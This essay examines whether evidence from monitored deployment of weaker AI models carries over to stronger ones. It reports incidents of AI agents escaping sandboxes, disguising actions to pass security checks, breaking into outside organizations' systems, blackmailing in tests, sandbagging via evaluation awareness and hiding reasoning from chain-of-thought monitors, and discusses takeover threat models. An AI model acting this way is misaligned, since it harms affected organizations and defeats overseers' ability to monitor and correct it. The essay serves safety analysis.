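In 2026, OpenAI gave some of its employees access to a model trained to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that it often looked for ways around restrictions, where earlier models had stopped and gone back to the user. In one case it got out of its restricted environment and published results that it had been told to share only inside the company. In another it disguised its actions to get past a security check. Each step could look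 acceptable by itself, so controls that judged one action at a time were poorly suited to stopping the sequence.

OpenAI's tests had not revealed any of this. The company paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions, and it built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

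OpenAI presents the episode as a success for iterative deployment, and there is a good case for that. Access was limited, the company was monitoring use, and it stopped when it saw a problem. It also reports that improving on tests built from incidents led to safer behavior in later use.

But the tests before use had missed these failures, so the first users were in effect testing the model. That was tolerable because the failures were mild. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results that its model had published, but other researchers had already seen them and used the method in their own work. The method was a better way to train a small language model and hurt nobody, but a leak of something dangerous would have been just as hard to reverse. The replay was also an easy test, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to incidents like the ones it replayed. By the rule of three, a few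 weeks of limited use can only rule out failures that are fairly frequent.

The episode is good evidence that a small, monitored release reveals failures that tests miss, but it does little to show that the same procedure would be safe for a model whose first serious failure could not be undone.

### Where findings get lost

OpenAI published this account on July 20, 2026. The same day, according to Fortune (2026), it found evidence that its own agents, which had been taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, were behind a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Monitoring had already picked up warning signs, but they did not reach the people who could act on them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team saw the signs in May, and that on-call staff decided after an alert on June 27 that the evaluation did not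 need to stop. OpenAI later acknowledged that the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 had not understood the significance of what the team had seen.

Anthropic already had evidence in its records but had not examined them closely enough. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity evaluations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. None of the organizations had noticed, according to Fortune (2026). The search had missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. This search found no other case as severe.

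Anthropic explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterward. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) doubts the company's assurance that it would notice if its models were badly misaligned, because it had overlooked these incidents until another company's troubles prompted it to look.

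Reading every transcript would not have been enough either. Anthropic tested new monitors on the incidents, including one that reads a model's chain of thought after the fact. That monitor missed the most serious incident, in which Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, uploaded malicious software to a public repository. The monitor judged from the model's reasoning that the whole environment was a simulation.

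From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people with access produced 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also prevented flagged exchanges from being recorded for review. Anthropic still had the raw transcripts and later used a model to search them. The search flagged 62 transcripts as high risk, not counting those from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate safety testing. Staff read all 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, but Anthropic concluded that other gaps of this kind were now more likely.

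People outside these companies know about such gaps mainly because the companies chose to disclose them. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, had to ask Anthropic twice whether anyone had kept network logs of the evaluations and who was supposed to review them. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, examine transcripts and question its staff.

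### From common faults to catastrophe

By monitoring how their models are used, developers have learned most about the mildest failures. OpenAI can measure how often its models invent tool results, track how the rate changes between releases, and often forecast it to within a factor of two. According to its GPT-5.4 system card, OpenAI also builds new tests from difficult conversations, partly because its models did so well on the older tests that the results were no longer very informative.

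Monitored use has also shown developers how criminals and spies use AI models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a suspected Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organizations and had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. In November 2025, Anthropic had described a suspected state-sponsored campaign of largely autonomous attacks. By the time of the new report, every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals, was working in a similar way. Laboratory tests can measure whether a model could help an attacker, but not what attackers will choose to do with it. However, Anthropic selected the most notable cases, so they don't show how common misuse is, and they exclude any attackers it failed to notice.

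There is less evidence about agents that exceed their authority. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* reports that Anthropic saw Claude Opus 4.6 aggressively acquire authentication tokens, which work like passwords, during internal pilot use. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes by hugobowne, reports that Anthropic's monitoring of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, found that fewer than one in 10,000 outputs circumvented a restriction and fewer than one in 500,000 were clearly dishonest. These figures put an upper limit on the rate of detected failures but do not measure how severe the worst failure could be. The incidents Anthropic disclosed that summer were more severe than any it had reported before, and its audits before release had given no warning of them. In August it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from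 "very low" to "low", a change The Next Web attributes to these and similar disclosures.

Monitored use has taught developers almost nothing directly about catastrophes. If Anthropic's search of the 133 million contractor exchanges missed nothing, the rule of three puts the rate of serious biological misuse below about one in 44 million exchanges. But nearly all of those users were just doing their jobs, so the figure is very weak evidence of what a determined attacker could achieve, and a single success might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

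The same weakness affects evidence about loss of control. According to a review by METR (2026), Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous, coherent goals of its own rested partly on monitoring of pilot use, but a scheming model would have behaved well during the pilot. In its four incidents, Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had used an improvised message board to communicate and to move through its network. Such behaviors are possible precursors to a loss of control, but nobody knows how often they would lead to one.

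## How much evidence about one model applies to a stronger one

When a developer releases a new model, most of what the developer knows about how it will behave in public use comes from earlier models. Transfer is how well evidence about one model applies to a stronger successor. Defenders of iterative deployment expect transfer to be high because each model is only somewhat stronger than the last. Critics expect it to fail at the point where a mistake can no longer be corrected.

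### A simple model of transfer

The effect of transfer is easiest to see in a small model with invented numbers. Suppose that the use of AI grows by a factor u with each generation of models, and that evidence grows in proportion to use. A share L of the existing evidence stays valid each time a new generation arrives. If the current generation has produced an amount of evidence E, the previous one produced E/u, of which LE/u is still valid. The generation before that produced E/u², of which L²E/u² is still valid, and so on. Adding these up gives

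usable evidence = E / (1 − L/u)

If use doubles each generation (u = 2) and half the evidence stays valid from one generation to the next (L = 0.5), the total is 4/3 of E, so all the earlier models together add only a third to the evidence from the current one. Even if all the evidence stayed valid, the total would be only twice E, because the latest generation accounts for about half of all use so far.

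Transfer increases the amount of usable evidence, but how fast that amount grows depends on how fast use grows. Suppose the evidence needed to show that a model is safe triples each generation, perhaps because stronger models can do more kinds of harm. Usable evidence only doubles, so it covers a third less of what is needed each generation, whatever the value of L. Raising L from 0.5 to 1 would increase usable evidence by half, which would offset exactly one generation of decline.

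Transfer matters much more on the day of release, when all the usable evidence about the new model is inherited from earlier ones. In the example, the inherited evidence is a third of what the model's own use will eventually provide. If L were 0.1, it would be about 5 percent. A developer can make up for low transfer by releasing the model cautiously and learning from its first mistakes, as long as those mistakes are reversible. If the first serious mistake could be irreversible, the developer has to rely on the inherited evidence.

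Civil aviation has had much better conditions for transfer. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), John Downer credits the reliability of airliners to designs that change slowly and spend a long time in service. Engineers could not have tested an airliner for a billion hours, but they could learn from decades of flights, including crashes, by similar aircraft. In the model, this corresponds to a high L and a u close to 1. If u is 1 and L is 0.95, the usable evidence is 20 times what a single generation provides. OpenAI, by contrast, went through four successive GPT-5 models in about seven months.

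The model simplifies by using one value of L for every kind of evidence, although evidence about invented tool results might transfer well while evidence about sabotage does not. The changes in misbehavior rates between GPT-5.4 and its predecessor showed that transfer is imperfect between closely related AI models, even for common faults. The model also measures evidence only by quantity. If researchers discover why a fault occurs, the explanation may apply to every later AI model and could be worth more than a billion trouble-free conversations.

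### The case for small steps

OpenAI's argument that developers can learn from one system how to make the next one safe depends on progress being continuous. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) defines a similar assumption more carefully and calls it approximate continuity. It assumes that general AI capabilities will not make large, sudden jumps as long as the inputs to AI development, such as computing power and research effort, increase fairly gradually.

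If AI capabilities improve continuously, developers can test their safety methods repeatedly and discover flaws that appear only in more capable systems. The methods also do not have to work on arbitrarily powerful systems, because developers can prepare for what might plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale and leave stronger systems for later. Shah and colleagues think that if AI instead went in a single step from chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, developers would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem.

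Approximate continuity does not limit how fast AI improves in calendar time. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that AI will automate research and greatly accelerate its own development, which would leave people very little time to notice problems and react. Progress could then be continuous in their sense even if each model were in use for only a few weeks. Much of the evidence about one model might apply to the next, but each model would produce little evidence before its successor arrived.

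Small losses also compound over many steps from one model to the next. If 95 percent of the evidence stays valid at each step, only 36 percent is still valid after 20 steps. Continuity is therefore a good reason to trust evidence from the previous model but a weaker reason to trust evidence from a much older one, so developers have to keep collecting new evidence.

Some researchers have become more optimistic because progress has come in small steps. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough. He argues that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure, because no new model will gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. He expects this because training a new model takes a lot of capital, models improve fairly slowly during training, and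 progress has been very smooth. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, also says that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as their models improve. The article still describes some of the biggest problems as far from solved.

*Putting up Bumpers* (2025), a plan by Anthropic alignment researcher Sam Bowman, requires less evidence to carry over from one model to the next. It compares safety checks to the bumpers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers audit a model with several largely independent methods, including examining its internal workings and trying to provoke misconduct. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, rewind part of the training, change it and try again. They continue to monitor the model after release. Because they audit every new model, it matters less whether the previous one was aligned, but the audits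 must still be able to detect misalignment in the new one.

Bowman doesn't consider any single auditing method reliable enough, but he expects about half a dozen good ones to catch potentially catastrophic misalignment in systems of roughly human-expert ability. He also warns that because developers keep changing the training until a model passes, they may select a misaligned model that the audits cannot detect. He thinks developers could plausibly repeat this process thousands of times if they had excellent audits of many kinds, but that even a handful of repetitions might be too many with only two or three audits.

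Adding audits can greatly reduce the share of passing models that are misaligned. Suppose that only one training attempt in 100 produces an aligned model, that aligned models always pass, and that each audit independently misses 20 percent of misaligned ones. About 80 percent of the models that pass two audits are then misaligned, compared with 0.6 percent of those that pass six. But this result depends heavily on the audits' errors being independent, and when engineers had separate teams write versions of the same program, the versions' errors were not.

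Bowman expects his approach to start failing once AI systems are substantially better than humans at reasoning. Such systems might get around the audits in ways that no human tester had thought of. Part of his evidence is also weaker now. In 2025 he wrote that there were essentially no natural cases of misalignment that thorough testing before release clearly could not have caught. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Its audits before release had given no warning, though better audits might have caught the problem.

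### Where trial and error breaks down

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that humanity will probably survive advanced AI if developers can see problems and fix them one by one. If AI does kill everyone, it will therefore mostly be in worlds where this process fails, and he thinks safety researchers should concentrate on those. Two common explanations for such a failure are a sudden jump in capabilities and an AI that deliberately deceives its developers, but Wentworth describes several others that require neither.

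Wentworth argues that training can hide problems. He imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop the software from reporting errors, so the dashboard improves but customers have as much trouble as before. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's responses and training favors the ones they like, has the same effect. It removes faults that the raters notice and favors faults that they consistently overlook. This can happen even if the model is neither clever nor deceptive.

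In the simple model of transfer, old evidence loses value because the new system is different. But evidence can also lose value when the system barely changes, if the developer has trained away the visible signs of a problem. Test results could then keep improving over a long period while the number of hidden faults grows.

Developers may also not know what to look for. Wentworth imagines asking an AI to design a cheap fusion generator. The generator works perfectly and people everywhere build one, but nobody has thought to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Leaded gasoline is a real example. It made engines run more smoothly, but a laboratory test of the fuel would not have revealed the damage it did to people over decades of widespread use.

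Asking an AI what to worry about would help only if people could check the answer. In another of Wentworth's examples, a medieval lord watches a stranger make gunpowder. One AI warns him that the powder will explode, and another says the procedure is a ceremony for seeing distant places. The lord doesn't know enough chemistry to tell which is right, and testing the powder would be dangerous.

Wentworth takes his last objection from Paul Christiano. Someone can find out by trial and error what persuades Bob to vote for Alice, because the result is easy to measure. It is much harder to find out this way whether a vote for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. If developers train AI systems on whatever they can measure, they may get systems that are very good at persuading people and no better at helping them.

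These examples show how feedback can fail, but not how often it will. Training on human feedback can fix some problems and hide others, and the balance may depend on how hard developers search for hidden faults. Wentworth's argument about where to concentrate research also doesn't establish that the dangerous worlds are likely.

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) replies with a thought experiment about an AI called Yunna, which is about as capable as a thousand very intelligent people. Its developers have trained it to be corrigible (to accept correction and shutdown), but the training data contain mistakes. Extremely careful researchers then try to improve it step by step. The essay agrees with Wentworth that this would probably fail, but doubts that anyone can know in advance that it must. Its rough estimates are a 25 percent chance of disaster from a sudden jump in capabilities,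 50 percent from deception and 70 percent from confusion about the goal. If these risks are independent, the chance of success is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11 percent.

The 11 percent is a guess, but the discussion that follows raises a real disagreement about evidence. The author compares Yunna to an algebra student. A student who passes harder and harder tests, with no teacher in the room and no way to cheat, probably understands algebra. Wentworth answers that training rewards a model for responses that look corrigible and doesn't directly act on the thinking that produces them. He believes that people who measure something easy in place of something hard usually misunderstand how the two are related, and would often do better to ignore the measurement. This is too pessimistic as a general rule, since tests of students predict a lot, but the objection is more serious when the test-taker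 may want to influence the result.

### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky's best-known argument against relying on experience, made in *AGI Ruin* (2022), is that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". He accepted that developers can gather information from weaker systems beforehand, and he thought people might solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

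Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They divide AI development into the periods before and after AI can kill everyone or resist correction. Developers have to align AI in the first period, and the alignment has to hold in the second, when nobody can safely test it. The book's online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, compares this to testing whether a co-worker, Bob, could be trusted as dictator of a country by making him mock dictator of a town. Bob might behave well in the town because the residents are watching and can still remove him, but he would have different options with an army under his command.

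Developers could try to simulate the dangerous situation by giving a weaker AI false evidence that it has a chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI fooled by this is less capable than the one they are worried about. It also sees fake weapons or escape routes, while a stronger AI might build real ones and understand them in detail. To apply the results to the stronger AI, researchers would need a theory of how AI minds change as they become more capable, and the first real test of that theory would come when an AI actually had a chance to take over.

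Even a large amount of evidence about one model may not show how a stronger one will behave. Newton's mechanics accurately predicted a huge range of phenomena, but it would fail for a spacecraft traveling near the speed of light. Before Einstein, the warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a regulator would dare to forbid such a mission because of that discrepancy when nearly all the other evidence supported the theory.

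In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky adds examples from engineering and war. One is the Mars Observer, which NASA launched in 1992 and lost contact with 11 months later, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidizer vapors had leaked past a valve, accumulated during the flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes, understood the physics very well and had tested extensively on the ground. Yudkowsky thinks the mission would have failed sooner without all of this. But no ground test had reproduced 11 months of leakage in zero gravity.

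Experience can also make people confident in the wrong defense. France built the Maginot Line based on the lessons of World War I and calculated that a German army would need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest. In 1940 the Germans got through faster than that, and France fell before it could use what it learned from the attack.

Methods for correcting errors may also fail. In 1982, NASA sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update to help its aging battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could not receive another update to repair the damage. Similarly, developers who plan to correct a misaligned AI after release depend on still being able to do so.

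### Learning something and learning enough

Christiano's objection to Yudkowsky was that having to succeed on the first critical try does not prevent developers from learning beforehand. After Yudkowsky published *Irretrievability*, several people discussing the essay replied that he had never denied this and had always been asking whether developers would learn enough.

Both sides accept that weaker systems provide evidence, and many on both sides expect a single critical try, so they disagree mainly about how much of that evidence applies to stronger systems. One participant pointed out that nothing in the essay shows how much applies in the case of AI. Another noted that Germany also had only one chance to invade France in 1940, and its plan worked. Having a single try makes failure more serious, but the chance of failure depends on how well people understand what they are doing.

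Joe Carlsmith makes a similar point in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024). Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try, since the water could be poisoned and the drinker would not get to learn from the mistake, but nobody worries about this because poison is so unlikely. People have also succeeded at difficult things on the first attempt, such as landing on the Moon, by practicing in safer situations that were similar enough to the real one. Carlsmith thinks the central worry about AI is that developers will not be able to practice this way, and that people should argue for this claim separately, because the need to succeed the first time does not establish it.

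Carlsmith also asks whether the world could avoid critical tries, which are situations where AI systems could disempower humanity if they chose to. A single AI might be strong enough to take over alone, and he thinks people should try to prevent this by keeping power widely distributed and improving defenses. But if people rely on other AI systems for defense, those systems might be able to take over by cooperating. Developers could limit communication between them, though this would probably be difficult with highly superintelligent systems. Even without communicating, many systems might seize power at about the same time, for example during a war. If they did so over a longer period, people would have more chance to stop each one before the next acted.

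If Carlsmith is right, society can partly control when it has to rely on evidence from weaker models applying to stronger ones. As long as no AI or group of AIs could succeed in taking over, developers can learn from a failed attempt. But keeping AIs unable to take over requires defenses to improve along with the models, and Carlsmith expects some kind of critical try, where a takeover attempt could succeed, to be hard to avoid if development continues without slowing.

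Another reply is that progress will be continuous. In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, an alignment researcher argues that there will be a long series of models, each with somewhat more ability and responsibility than the last. In the Bob analogy, there will be many Bobs, who work as interns, then as managers, then perhaps as mayors. A takeover could be the first sign of trouble only if some model developed secret goals, cared only about taking over, identified with future models and waited several generations for one of them to act. The researcher finds this very unlikely, because tendencies to act covertly should change gradually between models and show up first in smaller failures. On this view, if humanity still ended badly, it would be because people had many chances to prevent it and missed them all.

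Yudkowsky answers that continuous progress does not remove the gap between failures people can learn from and failures that kill them. Other critics in the same discussion add that a capable AI would have no reason to reveal its intentions while it could still be stopped. Success against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and other present problems would then have to generalize to a problem that had never appeared. One participant thinks an AI might try to take over with only a 10 percent chance of success if it expected stronger rivals to appear later. Such an attempt could be a useful warning, but a model almost certain to succeed would still be in a new situation.

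A new situation does not always produce new behavior; another participant observes that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that developers cannot fully test the case that matters, and the examples from space flight and war show that careful people can miss a fatal difference. But those examples do not show that AI systems will usually behave differently once they become powerful. A Lawfare review of the book lists what will happen before the first superhuman AI as one of three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares do not conclusively settle. Critics and defenders of iterative deployment make different predictions about that period. If misaligned tendencies appear early and grow gradually, developers should see increasingly serious failures. Misaligned models that are patient and capable would show few failures before they became dangerous,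 but one would also expect few failures from well-aligned models.

### What experiments on alignment training show

Experiments on current models cannot reproduce the first critical try, but they can measure whether good behavior learned in one kind of situation carries over to another. Anthropic saw it fail to carry over in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes did seriously harmful things in fictional scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) mainly attributes this to safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. That training had been sufficient when people mostly chatted with the models, but it didn't prepare them to work as agents with access to tools.

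Kutasov and colleagues then tested several ways of improving the training. They trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different example conversations and measured how often each version resorted to blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in scenarios staged to elicit these behaviors. They measured the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Added training examples | Amount | Misconduct in the tests |
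|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The AI resists similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with better ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | 1% |
| The AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples of the correct action helped surprisingly little, even though the situations closely resembled the test. Examples that also gave good reasons for the action worked much better. The most efficient training resembled the test least. It used conversations in which the AI gave advice, had no tools and faced no temptation of its own, and it achieved the same improvement as the largest set of staged temptations with about one twenty-eighth of the data. The advice had to be good, however. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution,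 Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the misconduct rate was 19 percent.

Training on staged temptations lowered the score on the original test but did not reduce misconduct in a broader automated audit that did not resemble the training. The model trained to give advice did best overall. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases similar to a test can make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Their warning is close to Wentworth's worry about hidden problems, although the experiment also shows a way to reduce the problem.

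A similar pattern appeared in Anthropic's released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on the staged temptations, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. In situations very different from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received the same training. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because the two models also differ in other ways.

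Other training also carried over to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The improvement from documents of this kind also lasted through later reinforcement learning, which could have undone it. These results are encouraging evidence for transfer between situations, but weaker evidence for transfer to stronger models, because the experiments changed the situation while the model's capability stayed about the same. None of the models could have taken over the world, so the experiments did not test whether behavior changes once a model can.

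In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a set of intended values before giving them the usual alignment training. They found that two models with identical alignment training could generalize to different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on earlier. A developer who reuses a successful alignment method on a new model therefore can't assume the same result if the earlier training has changed.

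Fixing one set of failures also hasn't prevented others. A year after the report on blackmail, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) described four further kinds of failure in frontier models working as agents. The models sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabeled data and coached whistleblowers. Researchers found these failures in tests, before they caused a disaster, as defenders of iterative deployment would hope. But the failures also suggest that success against blackmail was weak evidence about other misconduct.

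Kutasov and colleagues found which training generalized well by trying many variants and testing the models in situations unlike the training. This is a good example of learning from experience, but it depended on the researchers being able to see failures and try again.

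## How growing capability makes tests less reliable

Kutasov and colleagues could compare training methods because badly trained models misbehaved openly in their tests. A stronger model may recognize a test and behave well only during it. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and as it becomes more common, a good test result becomes weaker evidence of safety.

### What a pass is worth

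Bayes' rule shows how much a new piece of evidence should change a probability. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 25 percent chance that a new model is unsafe. A safe model passes a certain test 95 percent of the time, and an unsafe model that doesn't recognize the test passes 20 percent of the time. If the new model passes, the chance that it is unsafe falls to

(0.25 × 0.20) / (0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.95) = 0.066

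or about 7 percent. But suppose an unsafe model that recognizes the test passes 90 percent of the time. Replacing 0.20 with 0.90 gives 0.24, so a pass lowers the estimate only from 25 to 24 percent. The table adds a case in which an unsafe model recognizes the test half the time.

| How often an unsafe model recognizes the test | How often it passes | Chance the model is unsafe after a pass | Chance after a failure |
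|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 20% | 7% | 84% |
| Half the time | 55% | 16% | 75% |
| Always | 90% | 24% | 40% |

Even when unsafe models always recognize the test, a failure raises the estimated chance that a model is unsafe from 25 to 40 percent, but only about 6 percent of models fail. Ten passes in a row would lower the estimate to 16 percent if the results were independent. But a model that recognizes one test will probably recognize others like it, so the actual drop would probably be smaller.

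When unsafe models recognize a test, the overall pass rate also rises. If a quarter of models are unsafe, the share of all models that pass rises from 76 percent when the unsafe ones never recognize the test to 94 percent when they always do. A developer could see this rise and conclude that models were becoming safer when the share of unsafe ones had not changed.

### How often models recognize tests

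Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, was rare until recently. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported a rate of 1 to 2 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6 percent for experimental models trained with more reinforcement learning. Removing this awareness increased covert misbehavior and adding it reduced misbehavior, which suggests that the tests had made the models look safer than they were.

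A more recent comparison found the opposite error. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models respond to warnings during long tasks in a staged test and in similar situations from records of real Codex use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models wrote that they were in a test in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of the staged cases and 4.6 to 23.5 percent of the real ones. All six heeded the warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

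The likely explanation is that many models misunderstood the test. Those that correctly guessed it measured respect for warnings succeeded 61.3 percent of the time. Those that thought it measured resistance to malicious instructions succeeded only 22.8 percent of the time, perhaps because they took the warning for a trick. When Hsu and Arnesen then told models only that they were being evaluated, the results did not change significantly, but naming the right or wrong objective moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The test matched the real cases only approximately, and six models is a small sample.

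Evaluation awareness is hard to correct for because its effect on results varies, so developers can't subtract a fixed amount. It may help an unsafe model pass, but it may also cause a safe model to fail if the model misunderstands the test.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) explains that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models can look artificial to the next. Stronger models are better at noticing inconsistent tool replies, synthetic data and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a reaction. So tests, like old results, lose value with each generation, and developers have to make them more realistic just to learn as much as before.

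### The results for Claude Mythos 5.2

Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, did much better than Mythos 5 on a test of whether models stay inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox, and Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside it in 39 percent of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behavior in real use harder to predict.

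The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of the model before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic used a stricter measure, examining the model's internal activity for signs that it treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites rates of 43 percent for Mythos 5.2, 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

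Awareness of being tested could explain all of the fall from 39 to 3.1 percent, or less than half of it, depending on how often it affected Mythos 5.2's behavior. Suppose the model never misbehaved when awareness affected it, and otherwise still misbehaved 39 percent of the time. If awareness affected it in 96 percent of scenarios, the measured rate would be 0.04 × 39, or about 1.6 percent, so awareness could explain the whole improvement. If awareness affected it in 43 percent of scenarios, the measured rate would be about 22 percent, so most of the improvement would have to be real. The two awareness rates come from different tests, and a model may consider that a situation might be a test without changing what it does. Opus 5.5 did almost as well as Mythos 5.2 with less awareness, which is some evidence that the improvement is real.

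An informal experiment measured the effect directly on Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with stricter safeguards. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put models in an environment that tempts them to cheat. Adding a line that said the environment measured agents' behavior reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, but its predecessor Fable 5.1's rate only fell from 57 to 53 percent. Without the line, Fable 5.2 cheated 23 percentage points less than Fable 5.1, so the line's 27-point reduction was slightly larger than the effect of changing the model. peralice calls the comparison very tentative because the work took a couple of days and the comparison used a single environment.

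cheema objects that Anthropic reported how often Mythos 5.2 was aware of being tested but said almost nothing about how this changed its behavior. The objection is fair, because Bayes' rule requires an estimate of how often an unsafe model would pass, and a rate of awareness doesn't provide one.

Anthropic still rated the risk from misalignment as low, starting from its assessment of earlier models and considering only what had changed. thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with the rating but worries about the method. Anthropic acknowledged that the new model's greater ability to act covertly weakened parts of its argument, but judged that the conclusion still held. If it makes the same judgment about every small change, it could keep relying on the argument long after the argument stops being sound.

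### Reasoning that models do not write down

Developers can partly make up for unreliable tests by reading a model's chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, published in December 2025, concluded that this can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Researchers also usually rely on the chain of thought to find out that a model suspects it is being tested. If models write down less of their reasoning, developers will lose some of this evidence, and measurements of how often models voice suspicion will miss more cases where they are aware of a test.

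AISI used mathematics problems to measure how much models can do without writing down their steps. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), earlier models could solve problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 6 minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved ones that would take about 40. Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

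OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, measures how well models reason without a chain of thought and how well they control what it contains. Unwritten reasoning improves as a model gets better at predicting text in its initial training, and with some changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as their intelligence increases.

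Greater control doesn't prove an intention to deceive. In some of the tests, models with more control were no better at avoiding detection, according to Инк, a Russian business magazine. It also reports earlier OpenAI research in which a smaller model that reasoned at length in writing sometimes matched a stronger model that wrote less. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computing power, so developers may be able to keep some visibility if they are willing to accept the extra computation.

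A reassuring result about models' control over their own reasoning stopped applying within a few model releases. In March 2026, such control seemed a minor concern. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 could follow instructions about the content of its reasoning only 0.3 percent of the time, and that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers had reduced this control by more than a factor of ten. OpenAI found this encouraging. Later that year, Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* gave rates of 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5, 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9 percent for GPT-6 Astra. These three rates are comparable with one another but not directly with the March figure, because they come from shorter stretches of reasoning, which are easier to control.

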